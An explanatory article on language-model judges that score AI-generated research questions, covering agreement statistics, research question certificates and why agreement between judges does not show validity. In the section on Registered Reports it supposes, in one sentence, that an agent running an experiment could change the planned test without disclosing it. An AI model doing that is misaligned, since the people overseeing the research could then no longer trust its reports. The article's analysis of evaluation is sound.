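# Using language-model judges to score AI-generated research questions

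## Research questions, judges and measures of agreement

An AI research agent is software that does parts of a scientist's work, such as reading papers, proposing questions, running experiments and drafting manuscripts. It is built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. These agents propose research questions far faster than scientists can read them, so developers use other language models to sort the questions. A language model prompted to score or compare outputs is called a *judge*. Judges' scores help developers decide which questions an agent should pursue and which agent proposes better ones. Some developers also make the agent file a structured record with each question, called a *research question certificate*, so that the judge has more than one sentence to assess.

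### Gaps, questions, hypotheses and ideas

Researchers use several terms loosely, which matters because a judge's task depends on what it scores. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, distinguish between a gap, a research question and an idea. Suppose that every published study of trust in robots tested people one at a time. The *gap* is that nobody knows whether the findings hold when people meet a robot in a group.

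A *research question* turns that gap into something to investigate. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, a guide to research on human–robot interaction, gives a fitting example: does being in a group, rather than alone, change how people perceive robots? The question leaves both the method and the answer open.

A *hypothesis* states an expected answer to the research question. Here it might be that people who meet the robot in groups of three will report a different level of trust on a standard questionnaire from people who meet it alone. Thompson and Skau (2023), in *On the scope of scientific hypotheses*, define a scientific hypothesis as a statement about some natural phenomenon that researchers make before testing it and commit themselves to evaluate. They add that hypotheses vary in scope. For example, "groups will trust the robot less, by at least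 one point" is narrower than "groups will differ". The narrower hypothesis is more informative and more likely to be false, since the broader one is true whenever the narrower one is.

Finally, a *research idea* is a proposed way of answering the question. In the robot example, it could be an experiment in which a robot makes one scripted mistake during a shared task. The researchers randomly assign people to do the task alone or in groups of three, and everyone fills in the questionnaire privately afterwards.

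Some papers draw these distinctions differently. *ScholarEval* (2025), a system for evaluating research ideas, defines an "idea" as the problem, the research questions, any starting hypotheses and the method together. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also counts the method as part of the idea, along with the motivation. A judge of ideas in this broad sense has to consider whether the method would work and what it would cost. Sinhahajari and colleagues chose to study questions partly to avoid this. A judge of questions alone still has to decide whether a question is open, whether it is worth asking and whether any specialist would have thought of it. One gap can also support many good questions (do strangers differ from friends? does the size of the group matter?), so a question isn't wrong just because it differs from the one real scientists pursued.

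### Why models do the scoring

The most obvious reason to use language-model judges is the volume of ideas. An agent built by Si and colleagues, described in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A specialist who spent five minutes on each seed idea would need about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, for a single topic. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists cost, slowness and subjectivity among the drawbacks of expert review.

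Research questions also lack an answer key. Anyone can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable check for a question. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an idea's value is only weakly observable when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run. Older automatic grading needs a known right answer to compare an output with, whereas a model judge needs only instructions. This largely explains why model judging is what *HindSight* (2026) calls the dominant way of evaluating generated research ideas.

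The convenience of model judges doesn't show that they are accurate. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that people have adopted model judges without first checking them seriously. They identify four assumptions behind the practice: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they are cheap. For research questions, the last two are easy to accept, and most of the dispute is over the first two. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, add that having to recruit and instruct human raters forces people to work out what should be rated, a useful step they can skip when they only have to write a prompt.

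### Rubric scores and paired comparisons

Judges mostly work in one of two formats. To give a *rubric score*, the judge reads one question and a *rubric*, which contains the written criteria and scale it must apply, and returns a number, often with an explanation. Sinhahajari and colleagues, for example, have judges rate each question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addresses a gap, and they report the three scores separately.

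Two judges can rank research questions in much the same order but give them different scores. One may give mostly 7s and 8s where the other gives 4s and 5s. A rule such as "pursue everything above 6" would then pass nearly every question under the first judge and none under the second. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) describes this problem, and its rubric includes a description of each band of scores to reduce it.

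In a *paired comparison* the judge reads two proposals and picks the better one or declares a tie, so no scale is needed. Shahhosseini and colleagues say that one system, Chain of Ideas, compares proposals in an "idea arena" instead of scoring them singly because this gives steadier calibration. The result is only relative, so the best question in a poor batch still wins. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Four thousand proposals form almost eight million pairs, so Si and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament, which compares each proposal with only a few others that have similar records.

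In a paired comparison, a judge may favour whichever proposal it reads first. Careful researchers therefore run each pair twice, once in each order. A pair is an *order-sensitive case* unless the same proposal clearly wins both times.

Some designs fall between the two formats. In what Sinhahajari and colleagues call comparative scoring, the judge sees six questions in one prompt and gives each a rubric score, so it can compare each question with the others.

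### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement repeats across judges, prompts or runs. *Validity* is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) take both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, which links each to a kind of error. Random error lowers reliability. For example, a judge might give the same question a 5 today and a 7 tomorrow. Averaging over many runs reduces this error, but it does not remove systematic error, which lowers validity. A judge that adds two points whenever a question contains fashionable technical vocabulary is making a systematic error.

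A judge can be perfectly reliable and still be worthless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the example of a judge that always prefers the response in the first position. It gives the same verdicts when run again on the same pairs, so its *test–retest reliability* (its agreement with itself) is perfect, but those verdicts carry no information about the responses. Similarly, if five models on a panel all overrate fashionable vocabulary, this *shared error* will make them agree with one another, and adding a sixth model with the same bias will only make the agreement look more impressive.

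Validity is harder to establish, because someone first has to define "good". That means turning a broad notion (a good research question) into a precise definition (a question specialists would not have reached as the obvious next step), then into a rubric, and finally into a score. Each step can lose part of the original meaning. Among the kinds of evidence that Chehbouni and colleagues list, two matter most here. *Convergent validity* means that the scores correlate with another accepted measure of the same thing, which for research questions usually means expert ratings. *Predictive validity* means that the scores predict what should follow from quality, in this case better research.

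### Measuring agreement

Several statistics measure how well two sets of scores match, and they can differ widely for the same judge. Suppose an expert scores five questions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and three judges score the same questions.

| | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.20 |
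| Judge B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Judge C | 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.91 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Spearman correlation* applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts. Judge B puts the questions in the expert's order but gives the last one an outsized score, which lowers Pearson and leaves Spearman at 1. Judge A scores every question four points higher than the expert does, which affects neither correlation. Judge A picks the top question as well as the expert does, but its scores can't be used to decide which questions clear a fixed bar.

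*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner as the expert. Five questions form ten pairs, and Judge C reverses one of them. When there are no ties, guessing gets half the pairs right, so an accuracy of 60% is only ten percentage points better than guessing. Norman and colleagues, for instance, leave out pairs that the human rater called a tie when they compute the share of matching verdicts, so their figure isn't comparable with one that includes those pairs.

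*Cohen's kappa* applies when raters sort items into categories such as "approve" and "reject". It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain the chance term by imagining that each rater ignores the items and tosses a coin weighted to match that rater's own rate of positive verdicts.

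Two judges who each approve 90% of questions at random would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If two actual judges with the same approval rate agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Out of 100 questions, each judge rejects ten, but they reject only two of the same questions, and chance alone would produce about one. They therefore barely agree on which questions are bad, which matters if their job is to filter those out.

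Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. One calls 6 of them abnormal, the other calls 9 abnormal, and they agree on 17, or 85%. Their verdicts are more evenly split between normal and abnormal than the two judges' verdicts were between their categories, so chance agreement is only about 52% and kappa is 0.69. The raw agreement is almost the same as the two judges', but kappa is about six times as large.

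A low kappa may reflect a batch in which nearly every question deserved approval, which gave the raters little chance to show that they could tell good questions from bad. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with a coefficient that measures the internal consistency of yes/no rubric items. Even a scorer that makes no errors can get a coefficient of 0.52, because the value depends largely on the set of responses. It is safer to report approval rates next to kappa, and to give agreement on approvals and on rejections separately, which for the two judges above are 91% and 20%.

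*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the correction for chance to any number of raters, to missing scores and to numerical scales where a four-point miss should count more than a one-point miss. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were pooled and paired at random. Judge A always differs from the expert by four points, a squared difference of 16. Two scores drawn at random from their combined pool have an average squared difference of 13.3, so alpha is 1 − 16/13.3, or −0.20, even though the judge's scores correlate perfectly with the expert's. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.67 and 0.80.

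### Why experts are the reference

Each of these statistics compares the judge's scores with a reference set, usually scores from *domain experts*, who are researchers active in the question's field. Shahhosseini and colleagues call experts the gold standard because they can assess conceptual depth, originality and soundness in ways that are still hard to approximate with automatic measures. Experts may also know which experiments colleagues tried and quietly abandoned. The results of the research would be a firmer standard, but they can take years to arrive, while expert opinion is available now.

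Experts nonetheless disagree. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collects blind paired comparisons of research proposals from active researchers, calls the task inherently subjective. One person who studies robots might think the question about groups is urgent because robots will mostly work among groups, while another might think social psychology has already settled how groups shape trust, and neither would be mistaken. Other disagreement is avoidable. Chehbouni and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, complain that studies with human raters often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, so raters end up answering different questions. They repeat an older rule that researchers should show that human judgments "can be reliably elicited" before using them as the standard for validating automatic measures.

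A judge's agreement with experts is easier to interpret when more than one expert rates each question and the study reports how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts pick the same winner in 70% of pairs, a judge that matches one of them in 68% does about as well as another expert would, but the same 68% would be poor if the experts agreed in 95% of pairs. Averaging several experts' ratings gives a steadier standard than using one expert's because it cancels some of their individual tastes, but it does not cancel a prejudice they all share. A panel drawn from one school of thought may agree in dismissing a question that later proves fruitful, and no agreement statistic would reveal the error.

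## What a research question certificate records and how it is built

*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) presents a system that makes an AI agent write a research question certificate before anyone runs an experiment. The certificate records what the proposer thinks is going on and what result would change the proposer's mind. "When should an agent discover a new skill instead of combining old ones?" may be a good research question, but that sentence alone doesn't include either piece of information. Wang worries that an agent can imitate the form of a research proposal without having found a real problem, and that others will then implement and write up a question too vague to test anything.

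### From a topic to a research package

FirstResearch is a series of language-model steps. Each step produces a record with fixed fields, and ordinary software checks the record's format. The language model starts from a topic, defines its *primitives*, the basic terms that everything else depends on, and states its assumptions about them. It then builds a *mechanism model*, which lists the relevant variables and how they affect one another. Next, it searches the mechanism model for a *tension*, which can be a contradiction, a bottleneck or a trade-off. It writes candidate questions only after finishing these steps, and it drafts a certificate for each question.

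A gate checks every certificate and sends weak ones for repair. The system ranks the certificates, and an experiment designer designs the minimal test for the top one. In further steps, models criticize the result and log possible improvements for later rounds. The research package sent to the judge begins with the top certificate.

Wang puts derivation first on the principle that literature search should not replace working out the question. None of the pipeline's listed components searches the literature, so a certificate's claim that a question is new depends largely on what the model already knows.

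### A filled-in certificate

Wang gives one worked case, from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The rule it learns for choosing actions is a *policy*, and a *skill* is a policy it can reuse. A program that can already fetch a key and open a door could combine those two skills or learn a single new skill for the whole task. The test takes place in a *gridworld*, a simple simulated map of squares.

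Wang's account of the case covers the topic, question, hypothesis and experiment. The other entries in this table are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | When an agent should discover a new skill and when it should compose existing ones | Wang |
| Primitive definitions | The overlap ratio of two skills is the share of squares on their usual routes that both routes use. | Illustrative |
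| Assumptions | Two skills often call for different actions in a square they share. Both approaches get the same amount of training. | Illustrative |
| Mechanism model | More shared squares cause more conflicts between skills, and more conflicts cause more failed tasks. A single new skill avoids these conflicts. | Illustrative |
| Tension | Reusing skills saves training, but skills that overlap may get in each other's way. | Illustrative |
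| Research question | Above what overlap ratio does composing existing skills work worse than discovering one new skill for the combined goal? | Wang |
| Hypothesis | There is a threshold ratio beyond which composition does worse than discovery. | Wang |
| Minimal test | Vary the overlap between skills in a multi-task gridworld, and compare composed policies with newly discovered ones. | Wang |
| Expected observations | Composed policies complete more tasks at 10% overlap and fewer at 80%. | Illustrative |
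| Falsifier | The two approaches never change places between 10% and 80%. | Illustrative |
| Failure update rule | If composition never falls behind, revise the assumption about conflicting actions. If it is behind even at 10%, revise the claim that overlap is what hurts it. | Illustrative |

A certificate also carries quality scores, which the gate uses.

The definitions stop the proposer from changing the meaning of "overlap" once the results are in, which matters because overlap in squares and overlap in actions could give quite different thresholds. Listing the assumptions lets other people dispute them before anyone spends money. The mechanism model commits the proposer to a reason as well as a prediction, and the tension explains why the answer isn't obvious. The expected observations and the falsifier state in advance which results would support the prediction and which would refute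 it, so the proposer can't count any result as a success.

The failure update rule, the least familiar field, requires the proposer to say beforehand which belief they will revise if a prediction fails. Almost anything could be at fault, such as the assumption about conflicts, the amount of training, or the layout of the map. Without the rule, a proposer who wants to keep the hypothesis can always blame the map. Wang wants a failed experiment to change a specific assumption rather than yield only "a vague negative result".

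Wang slightly overstates the case in describing the finished question as a falsifiable threshold claim, because the hypothesis is that a threshold exists, without specifying where. If composition still works well at 80% overlap, the proposer can answer that the threshold must be at 90%. The illustrative falsifier prevents this by naming a range. The question also assumes part of its own answer, that a threshold exists.

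### The gate, the repair and the ranking

The gate has four hard rules, and a certificate that breaks one can't go forward as it stands. The certificate must contain

- a non-empty falsifier;
- a non-empty summary of the mechanism;
- a score of at least 3 out of 5 for *first-principles derivation*, meaning how well the question follows from the stated definitions and assumptions;
- a score of at least 3 out of 5 for falsifiability.

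The first two rules require only that the fields contain some text. "The experiment does not work" would pass as a falsifier, and the falsifiability score would have to catch it.

Soft rules trigger a request for improvement when a certificate is weak on derivation, mechanism clarity, novelty, experimentability (how readily someone could test the question) or adherence to the topic. They also do so when it lacks explicit language about the boundaries of a mechanism. Wang counts thresholds, phase transitions, failure regimes, nonlinear trade-offs and interactions between mechanisms as boundary language. The purpose is to sharpen valid but generic questions. "Does overlap affect composition?" would probably trigger a request, while "Above what overlap does composition fail?" already contains boundary language.

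If any rule, hard or soft, produces a suggestion, a repair step revises the certificate once and the gate scores the new version. The system then sorts the certificates by average score and breaks ties by novelty, mechanism clarity, falsifiability, experimentability and derivation, in that order. Even though the system is built around falsifiers, a certificate with 5 for novelty and 4 for falsifiability ranks above one with the same average and those two scores reversed.

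The boundary rule also suits some questions better than others. Whether a particular gene contributes to a disease is a good question, but it has no threshold. A repair step required to add boundary language could add a threshold that nobody has reason to expect.

In Wang's benchmark, FirstResearch and three simpler prompt-based systems each produced ten packages, one per topic, and all 40 passed the gate. Any difference between the systems therefore had to come from the judges' scores.

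### Two other ways to record a falsifier

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, a separate project from FirstResearch, introduce a benchmark called Lit2Test. Each model reads the same four related papers and writes a proposal in six fields:

- *literature gap*: a tension, limitation or missing comparison visible across the papers;
- *hypothesis*: a prediction of which way a difference will go, under what conditions and why;
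- *minimal test*: the least work that could show whether the prediction is right, with its data, control condition, steps and budget;
- *decisive metric*: the one measurement that settles whether the mechanism is at work;
- *supporting result*: a finding that would count in the hypothesis's favour;
- *falsifying result*: a finding that would show the hypothesis to be wrong.

One set of papers concerns how models answer questions about long documents. One paper reports that a model invents fewer facts when it is made to retrieve relevant passages first and then reason over them. Another suggests that retrieving more text is enough. A good proposal for this set gives both methods the same amount of retrieved text and measures how the rate of unsupported claims changes as that amount grows. Overall accuracy would be a poor decisive metric because it could improve for many reasons.

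Lit2Test has no field for the research question. A proposal goes straight from the gap to a hypothesis, so a reader has to infer the question. It also has no separate list of assumptions and no failure update rule. However, it ties the proposal to actual papers and requires the author to choose a single measurement, and a FirstResearch certificate has no field for either.

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach with IdeaSpark, a system that searches the literature for an unsolved problem, proposes a method and adds a one-paragraph *falsification prediction*. The prediction describes a minimal experiment and the direction its measurements should move. If the proposal makes a claim about a mechanism, it must also name one *load-bearing variable* (the quantity the claim depends on) and a *negative control* (a version of the experiment in which the benefit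 should disappear if the mechanism is real).

The example is about training models to reason over long documents. A standard training method gives each answer one overall score and credits every part of the answer equally. The proposed method gives more credit to the few steps that decide whether the answer is right. The load-bearing variable is the share of credit those steps receive. The minimal experiment trains two copies of a model, one with each method, using the same data and computing power. The new method's advantage should grow as documents get longer, from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The negative control gives the same share of credit to randomly chosen steps instead. If accuracy on the longest documents stays high, the method works but the explanation is wrong.

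A plain falsifier could easily miss that possibility. In the skills example, composition might get worse at high overlap because those maps are harder, which would produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues also require the control to predict a change in the task's outcome. This rules out a circular test they say keeps recurring, in which someone sets a variable to zero and then confirms that it is zero.

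| | FirstResearch | Lit2Test | ResearchStudio-Idea's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Separate model | Part of the hypothesis | One load-bearing variable |
| Experiment | Minimal test | Minimal test with control and budget | Minimal experiment with negative control |
| Measurement | No separate field | One decisive metric | Metrics that should move |
| Results named in advance | Expected observations and falsifier | Supporting and falsifying results | Direction of change, and effect of the control |
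| Response to failure | Failure update rule | No field | No field |

ResearchStudio-Idea protects its prediction more strictly than FirstResearch does. An audit may send a proposal back for revision, but the prediction and the computing budget must stay identical, byte for byte, from the first draft to the final output. Software compares the versions and rejects any change to either. Wang describes no such lock in FirstResearch, where the repair step works on the whole certificate. A repair can make a falsifier stricter or more lenient, and the lock prevents both.

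Neither alternative requires numbers. Wang and colleagues accept a qualitative falsifier if the metric, the comparison and the contradictory observation are clear. Zhao and colleagues leave numerical thresholds out of their predictions. In their example, they predict "materially higher" accuracy on long documents, so people could disagree about whether a gain of half a percentage point counts.

The two projects also give their judges different parts of each proposal. Zhao and colleagues cut every proposal down to its title, motivation and method before judging, so the falsification prediction has no direct effect on the scores. In Lit2Test the judge receives all six fields, but in a control experiment it did not systematically prefer proposals with the falsifying result filled in to otherwise identical ones without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that filling in this field makes a proposal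 easier to check without making it better.

### Whether an agent can run the test

A minimal test can be clearly described and still be too hard for the agent that has to run it. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving its proposal writer a description of that agent. HARPA traces a chain of related papers from a starting paper and drafts a hypothesis. It then makes the hypothesis more specific by generating at least 20 questions about it and answering them from the literature. Next it lists the key variables and the values that earlier studies tried, with a source for each, and looks for a little-studied combination. If the model adds a standard metric without support from the literature, HARPA labels it "LLM-recommended". The same label would be useful in a certificate, because readers can't otherwise tell a sourced assumption from a guess.

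Experts rated HARPA's proposals 0.78 points higher for feasibility than those of a strong earlier system, on a ten-point scale, and 0.85 points higher for grounding in the literature. Ratings for novelty and overall quality were similar. Vasu and colleagues then gave proposals to CodeScientist, an agent that writes and runs experiments in code. It succeeded on 20 of 40 HARPA proposals, against 11 of 40 in the comparison group. A run counted as a success if the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, whether or not the result supported the hypothesis. This is the right way to measure testability, but it doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running. With only 40 runs per group, the difference is also of borderline statistical significance.

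The team also used records of past runs to train a model that predicts which of two proposals CodeScientist is more likely to complete. It scored 0.28 higher than the untrained version, a relative gain of 53%. Its predictions reflect the agent's limits, so a proposal that needs human participants ranks low for CodeScientist but could rank higher for a more capable agent. Whether a test is feasible therefore depends partly on who will run it, and a certificate has no field for this.

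### The precedent in Registered Reports

Wang and colleagues say they adapted Lit2Test's format from Registered Reports, which already gave scientists a way to name disconfirming results in advance. Chambers and Tzavella (2021), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe a Registered Report as a publication whose study proposal is peer reviewed and accepted before the research begins. Wang's *FirstResearch* does not cite Registered Reports, but the certificate follows much the same logic.

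*Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) explains how Registered Reports work. Researchers submit their introduction, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers assess the question and the methods, and can ask for changes before the study is done. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the outcome. The researchers then do the study and submit the full paper, and reviewers check whether the study followed the plan.

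Henderson and Chambers recommend a summary table that lists each research question with its hypothesis, sampling plan, analysis, and the results that would confirm or disconfirm the prediction. A certificate is close to one row of that table and is far less detailed than the full plan. The plan should let another researcher in the field repeat the study without asking for more information, and should include even the order in which the researchers will apply their criteria for excluding data.

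Registered Reports also include an *outcome-neutral check*, which confirms that an experiment could answer its question. Neither FirstResearch nor Lit2Test has a separate field for this check. In the skills example, the researchers would count how often the two skills used the same squares. If the maps meant to produce high overlap produced little, failing to find a threshold would not be evidence for or against the hypothesis. Without this check, the failure update rule could lead the proposer to abandon a sound assumption because of a faulty map.

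There is some evidence that the format works for human scientists. According to *Registered reports in forensic science*, early research links it to more realistic proportions of positive results and higher perceived quality. There is little reason to expect the same from certificates. Scientists keep to a Registered Report because a journal has promised to publish the study and reviewers check at the end for departures from the plan. FirstResearch has no equivalent second stage, so an agent that later runs the experiment could change the test without disclosing it.

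### What a reader can and cannot check

Software can check little more than whether a certificate's fields are present. Zhao and colleagues say that their automatic checks don't assess whether a section's content is correct or whether the claim is new.

A person or a judge can also check whether the fields fit together. The minimal test should vary what the hypothesis is about, and the failure update rule should name an assumption the proposer made. The skills certificate has a flaw of this kind. Wang's full question is about multi-task reinforcement learning environments in general, but the test uses a gridworld. A negative result would be evidence against the threshold in that gridworld, but would be almost no evidence against the broader claim.

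A reader can also ask whether the test could produce the falsifier. If the researchers tried only overlap ratios between 70% and 80%, they might never see the two approaches swap ranks, even if the hypothesis were true. If they planned to stop as soon as composition did worse once, they could never get the result that would reject the hypothesis.

A certificate doesn't establish that its assumptions are true, and it can't list them all. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that a complete list of the assumptions behind a derivation is arguably infinite, and suggests giving more weight to those that aren't obvious. For example, the illustrative certificate omits the assumption that a new skill is equally easy to learn on every map. If high-overlap maps also make learning easier, the threshold may be unrelated to conflict between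 skills.

A coherent mechanism is weak evidence too. Abram recalls the reports of neutrinos travelling faster than light. Theorists produced several plausible explanations for the effect before the reports turned out to be wrong. Language models are good at writing plausible explanations, so a plausible entry in the mechanism field should give little reassurance.

Checking whether a question is new requires a literature search, because a proposal can be internally sound and still repeat published work. One IdeaSpark run proposed a mathematical guarantee for an existing algorithm called Sticky Track-and-Stop. The proposal cited its research patterns correctly and applied them properly, but a search on the specific mechanism found a 2025 paper that had already proved such a guarantee, and the system abandoned the idea.

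Importance is even harder to assess, because a trivial question can have an excellent certificate. An agent could ask how many blank lines in a prompt would lower a model's accuracy by one percentage point. That question includes a threshold, and the agent could supply a clear mechanism, a test that is easy to run and a precise falsifier. Registered Reports also leave judgments of importance to people. Henderson and Chambers, who call importance subjective, note that reviewers always assess whether a question is empirically valid, but only some journals also ask them to judge whether it is important.

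## Rubric scores and agreement between judges

Wang tested whether certificates lead to better-rated questions by comparing FirstResearch with three other systems on ten topics about AI agents, such as how agents choose tools and how to build benchmarks for agents. Each of the other systems imitates a published research agent. CoScientist generates hypotheses, stages a debate about them, then ranks and revises them. AgentLab simulates a literature review, plans an experiment and adds criticism from a simulated professor. TreeSearchScientist drafts several lines of research, picks one for its novelty and feasibility, and expands it. All four systems used the same underlying model and output format.

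### The first judge's scores

A DeepSeek model judged the 40 research packages, and Wang hid the systems' names from it where possible. The judge scored each package from 0 to 5 on five dimensions. It also gave an overall score from 1 to 10, as a paper reviewer might.

| | FirstResearch | TreeSearchScientist | CoScientist | AgentLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 4.50 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
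| Falsifiability | 4.90 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.80 |
| Mechanism clarity | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.50 |
| Experimentability | 4.90 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| **Average of the five** | **4.76** | **4.32** | **4.18** | **4.12** |
| Overall score (1–10) | 8.10 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.50 |

FirstResearch leads TreeSearchScientist, the best of the other systems, by 0.44 points. The whole lead comes from mechanism clarity (1.00 higher), novelty (0.80) and derivation (0.60). On falsifiability and experimentability, TreeSearchScientist got full marks for every package and FirstResearch fell just short. It is surprising that the certificate brought no gain here, since the falsifier and the minimal test are two of its main selling points. But this doesn't show that TreeSearchScientist writes better falsifiers, because each figure is an average over ten packages and a gap of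 0.10 could be a single point on a single package. Both systems scored so close to the maximum on these two dimensions that the rubric had almost no room to show a difference.

FirstResearch leads by 0.3 on the ten-point overall score, which is proportionally less than half its lead on the five dimensions. This may be because the rubric explicitly scores derivation and mechanism clarity, which FirstResearch has dedicated steps to produce. In Wang's ablation, removing the mechanism model lowered its score by about a point.

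### What the second judge adds

Wang then had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model from a different company, score the same 40 packages with the same rubric. The averages were 4.86 for FirstResearch, 4.38 for TreeSearchScientist, 4.28 for CoScientist and 4.16 for AgentLab. The order stayed the same, and FirstResearch's lead grew slightly, to 0.48. Across the packages, the two judges' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.865 and a Spearman correlation of 0.894. The judges put the same system first on eight of the ten topics.

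That is fairly high agreement for this kind of task. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), five models scored reports of research ideas, and the correlation between each judge's scores and the average of the other four ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. Wang's check makes it unlikely that the ranking is peculiar to DeepSeek. But because Gemini scored the same packages, the check can't show whether FirstResearch would do as well if it ran again.

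The match on eight topics out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges who usually favour the same system will often agree by chance. If each judge put FirstResearch first on nine of the ten topics, chosen at random, they would name the same winner about 81% of the time. With only ten topics, the 95% confidence interval around 80% is also wide, from about 44% to 97%.

The correlation has a similar weakness because it pools the packages from all four systems. Both judges scored FirstResearch about half a point above the rest, which would produce some correlation even if they disagreed about every package within each system. Wang doesn't report the correlations within each system's ten packages, which would show whether the judges can tell a good FirstResearch question from a weak one.

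Scores near the maximum make that distinction even harder. DeepSeek gave FirstResearch 238 of 250 possible points, including every point for mechanism clarity. Such high scores leave little room to separate a sound question from an outstanding one.

A full-point difference in mechanism clarity across ten topics is hard to attribute to chance. CoScientist and AgentLab are only three points apart out of 250, so their order means little. The result also doesn't show how FirstResearch compares with the published agents, because Wang's versions are prompts without the originals' code, tools, human feedback or search budgets. Every topic concerns AI agents, a field where it is often easy to propose a threshold and test it in software. The safest conclusion is that two language models, given this rubric, scored FirstResearch's packages above those of three fairly simple prompt-based systems. The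 scores don't establish that its questions are better, and no domain expert rated them.

### Why agreement is not validity

A small calculation illustrates how much reliability and validity can differ. It does not estimate how DeepSeek, Gemini or any other model behaves.

Suppose that research questions differ in two ways. One is *merit*, the quality that the judge is supposed to measure. The other is *surface form*: fluent prose, confident claims and the right technical vocabulary. Merit and surface form are independent of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Every judge scores a question like this:

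score = 0.4 × merit + 0.8 × surface form + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.12 and is independent between judges, so the variance of a judge's scores is 0.4² + 0.8² + 0.12 = 0.92. Two judges' scores differ only in the noise, so their covariance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Their correlation is 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87, almost exactly what Wang found. But the correlation between each judge's scores and merit is only 0.4 / √0.92, or 0.42.

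If all these quantities are normally distributed, the two judges will pick the same winner in about 84% of pairs, but each will pick the question with more merit in only about 64%.

Adding judges barely improves the correlation between scores and merit. Averaging five judges' scores cuts the noise variance from 0.12 to 0.024 but raises the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.44, and an infinite number of judges would raise it only to 0.45. Averaging doesn't remove the judges' bias toward surface form because they share it.

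Now swap the weights, so that merit counts for 0.8 and surface form for 0.4.

| | Judges who mostly reward form | Judges who mostly reward merit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One judge's correlation with merit | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Five-judge average's correlation with merit | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The second set of judges is far better, but the correlation between judges is the same in both sets. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which set they came from without outside information about merit, such as ratings from domain experts.

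Agreement is still worth measuring because low agreement limits how well the judges' scores can correlate with merit. If two such judges correlated at 0.2, with independent noise making up the rest of their scores, neither could correlate with merit at more than about 0.45. High agreement raises this limit, but it doesn't show that either judge's correlation with merit is close to it.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

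*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports real data from judges somewhat like the first set. Three people and five language models rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Two of the three rubrics required subjective judgments of whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained made-up content. The third, task quality, set constraints that a rater could verify.

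| Average correlation between | Acceptable language | Made-up content | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.530 |
| Two people | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.474 |
| A model and a person | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.418 |

Agreement among the models is not enough to show that they could replace people on the subjective rubrics. The models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level that people reached among themselves. On task quality, it was 88%.

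Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the scores of up to five models. They compared each average with the mean score of two people, and did the same for a third, held-out person. The correlations given here are approximate conversions from the angles they report. For acceptable language, the correlation rose from 0.25 with one model to 0.38 with five, and they project a limit of about 0.40 however many models are averaged. The held-out person's correlation was 0.43. For task quality, an average of only two models agreed with the mean slightly better than the held-out person did.

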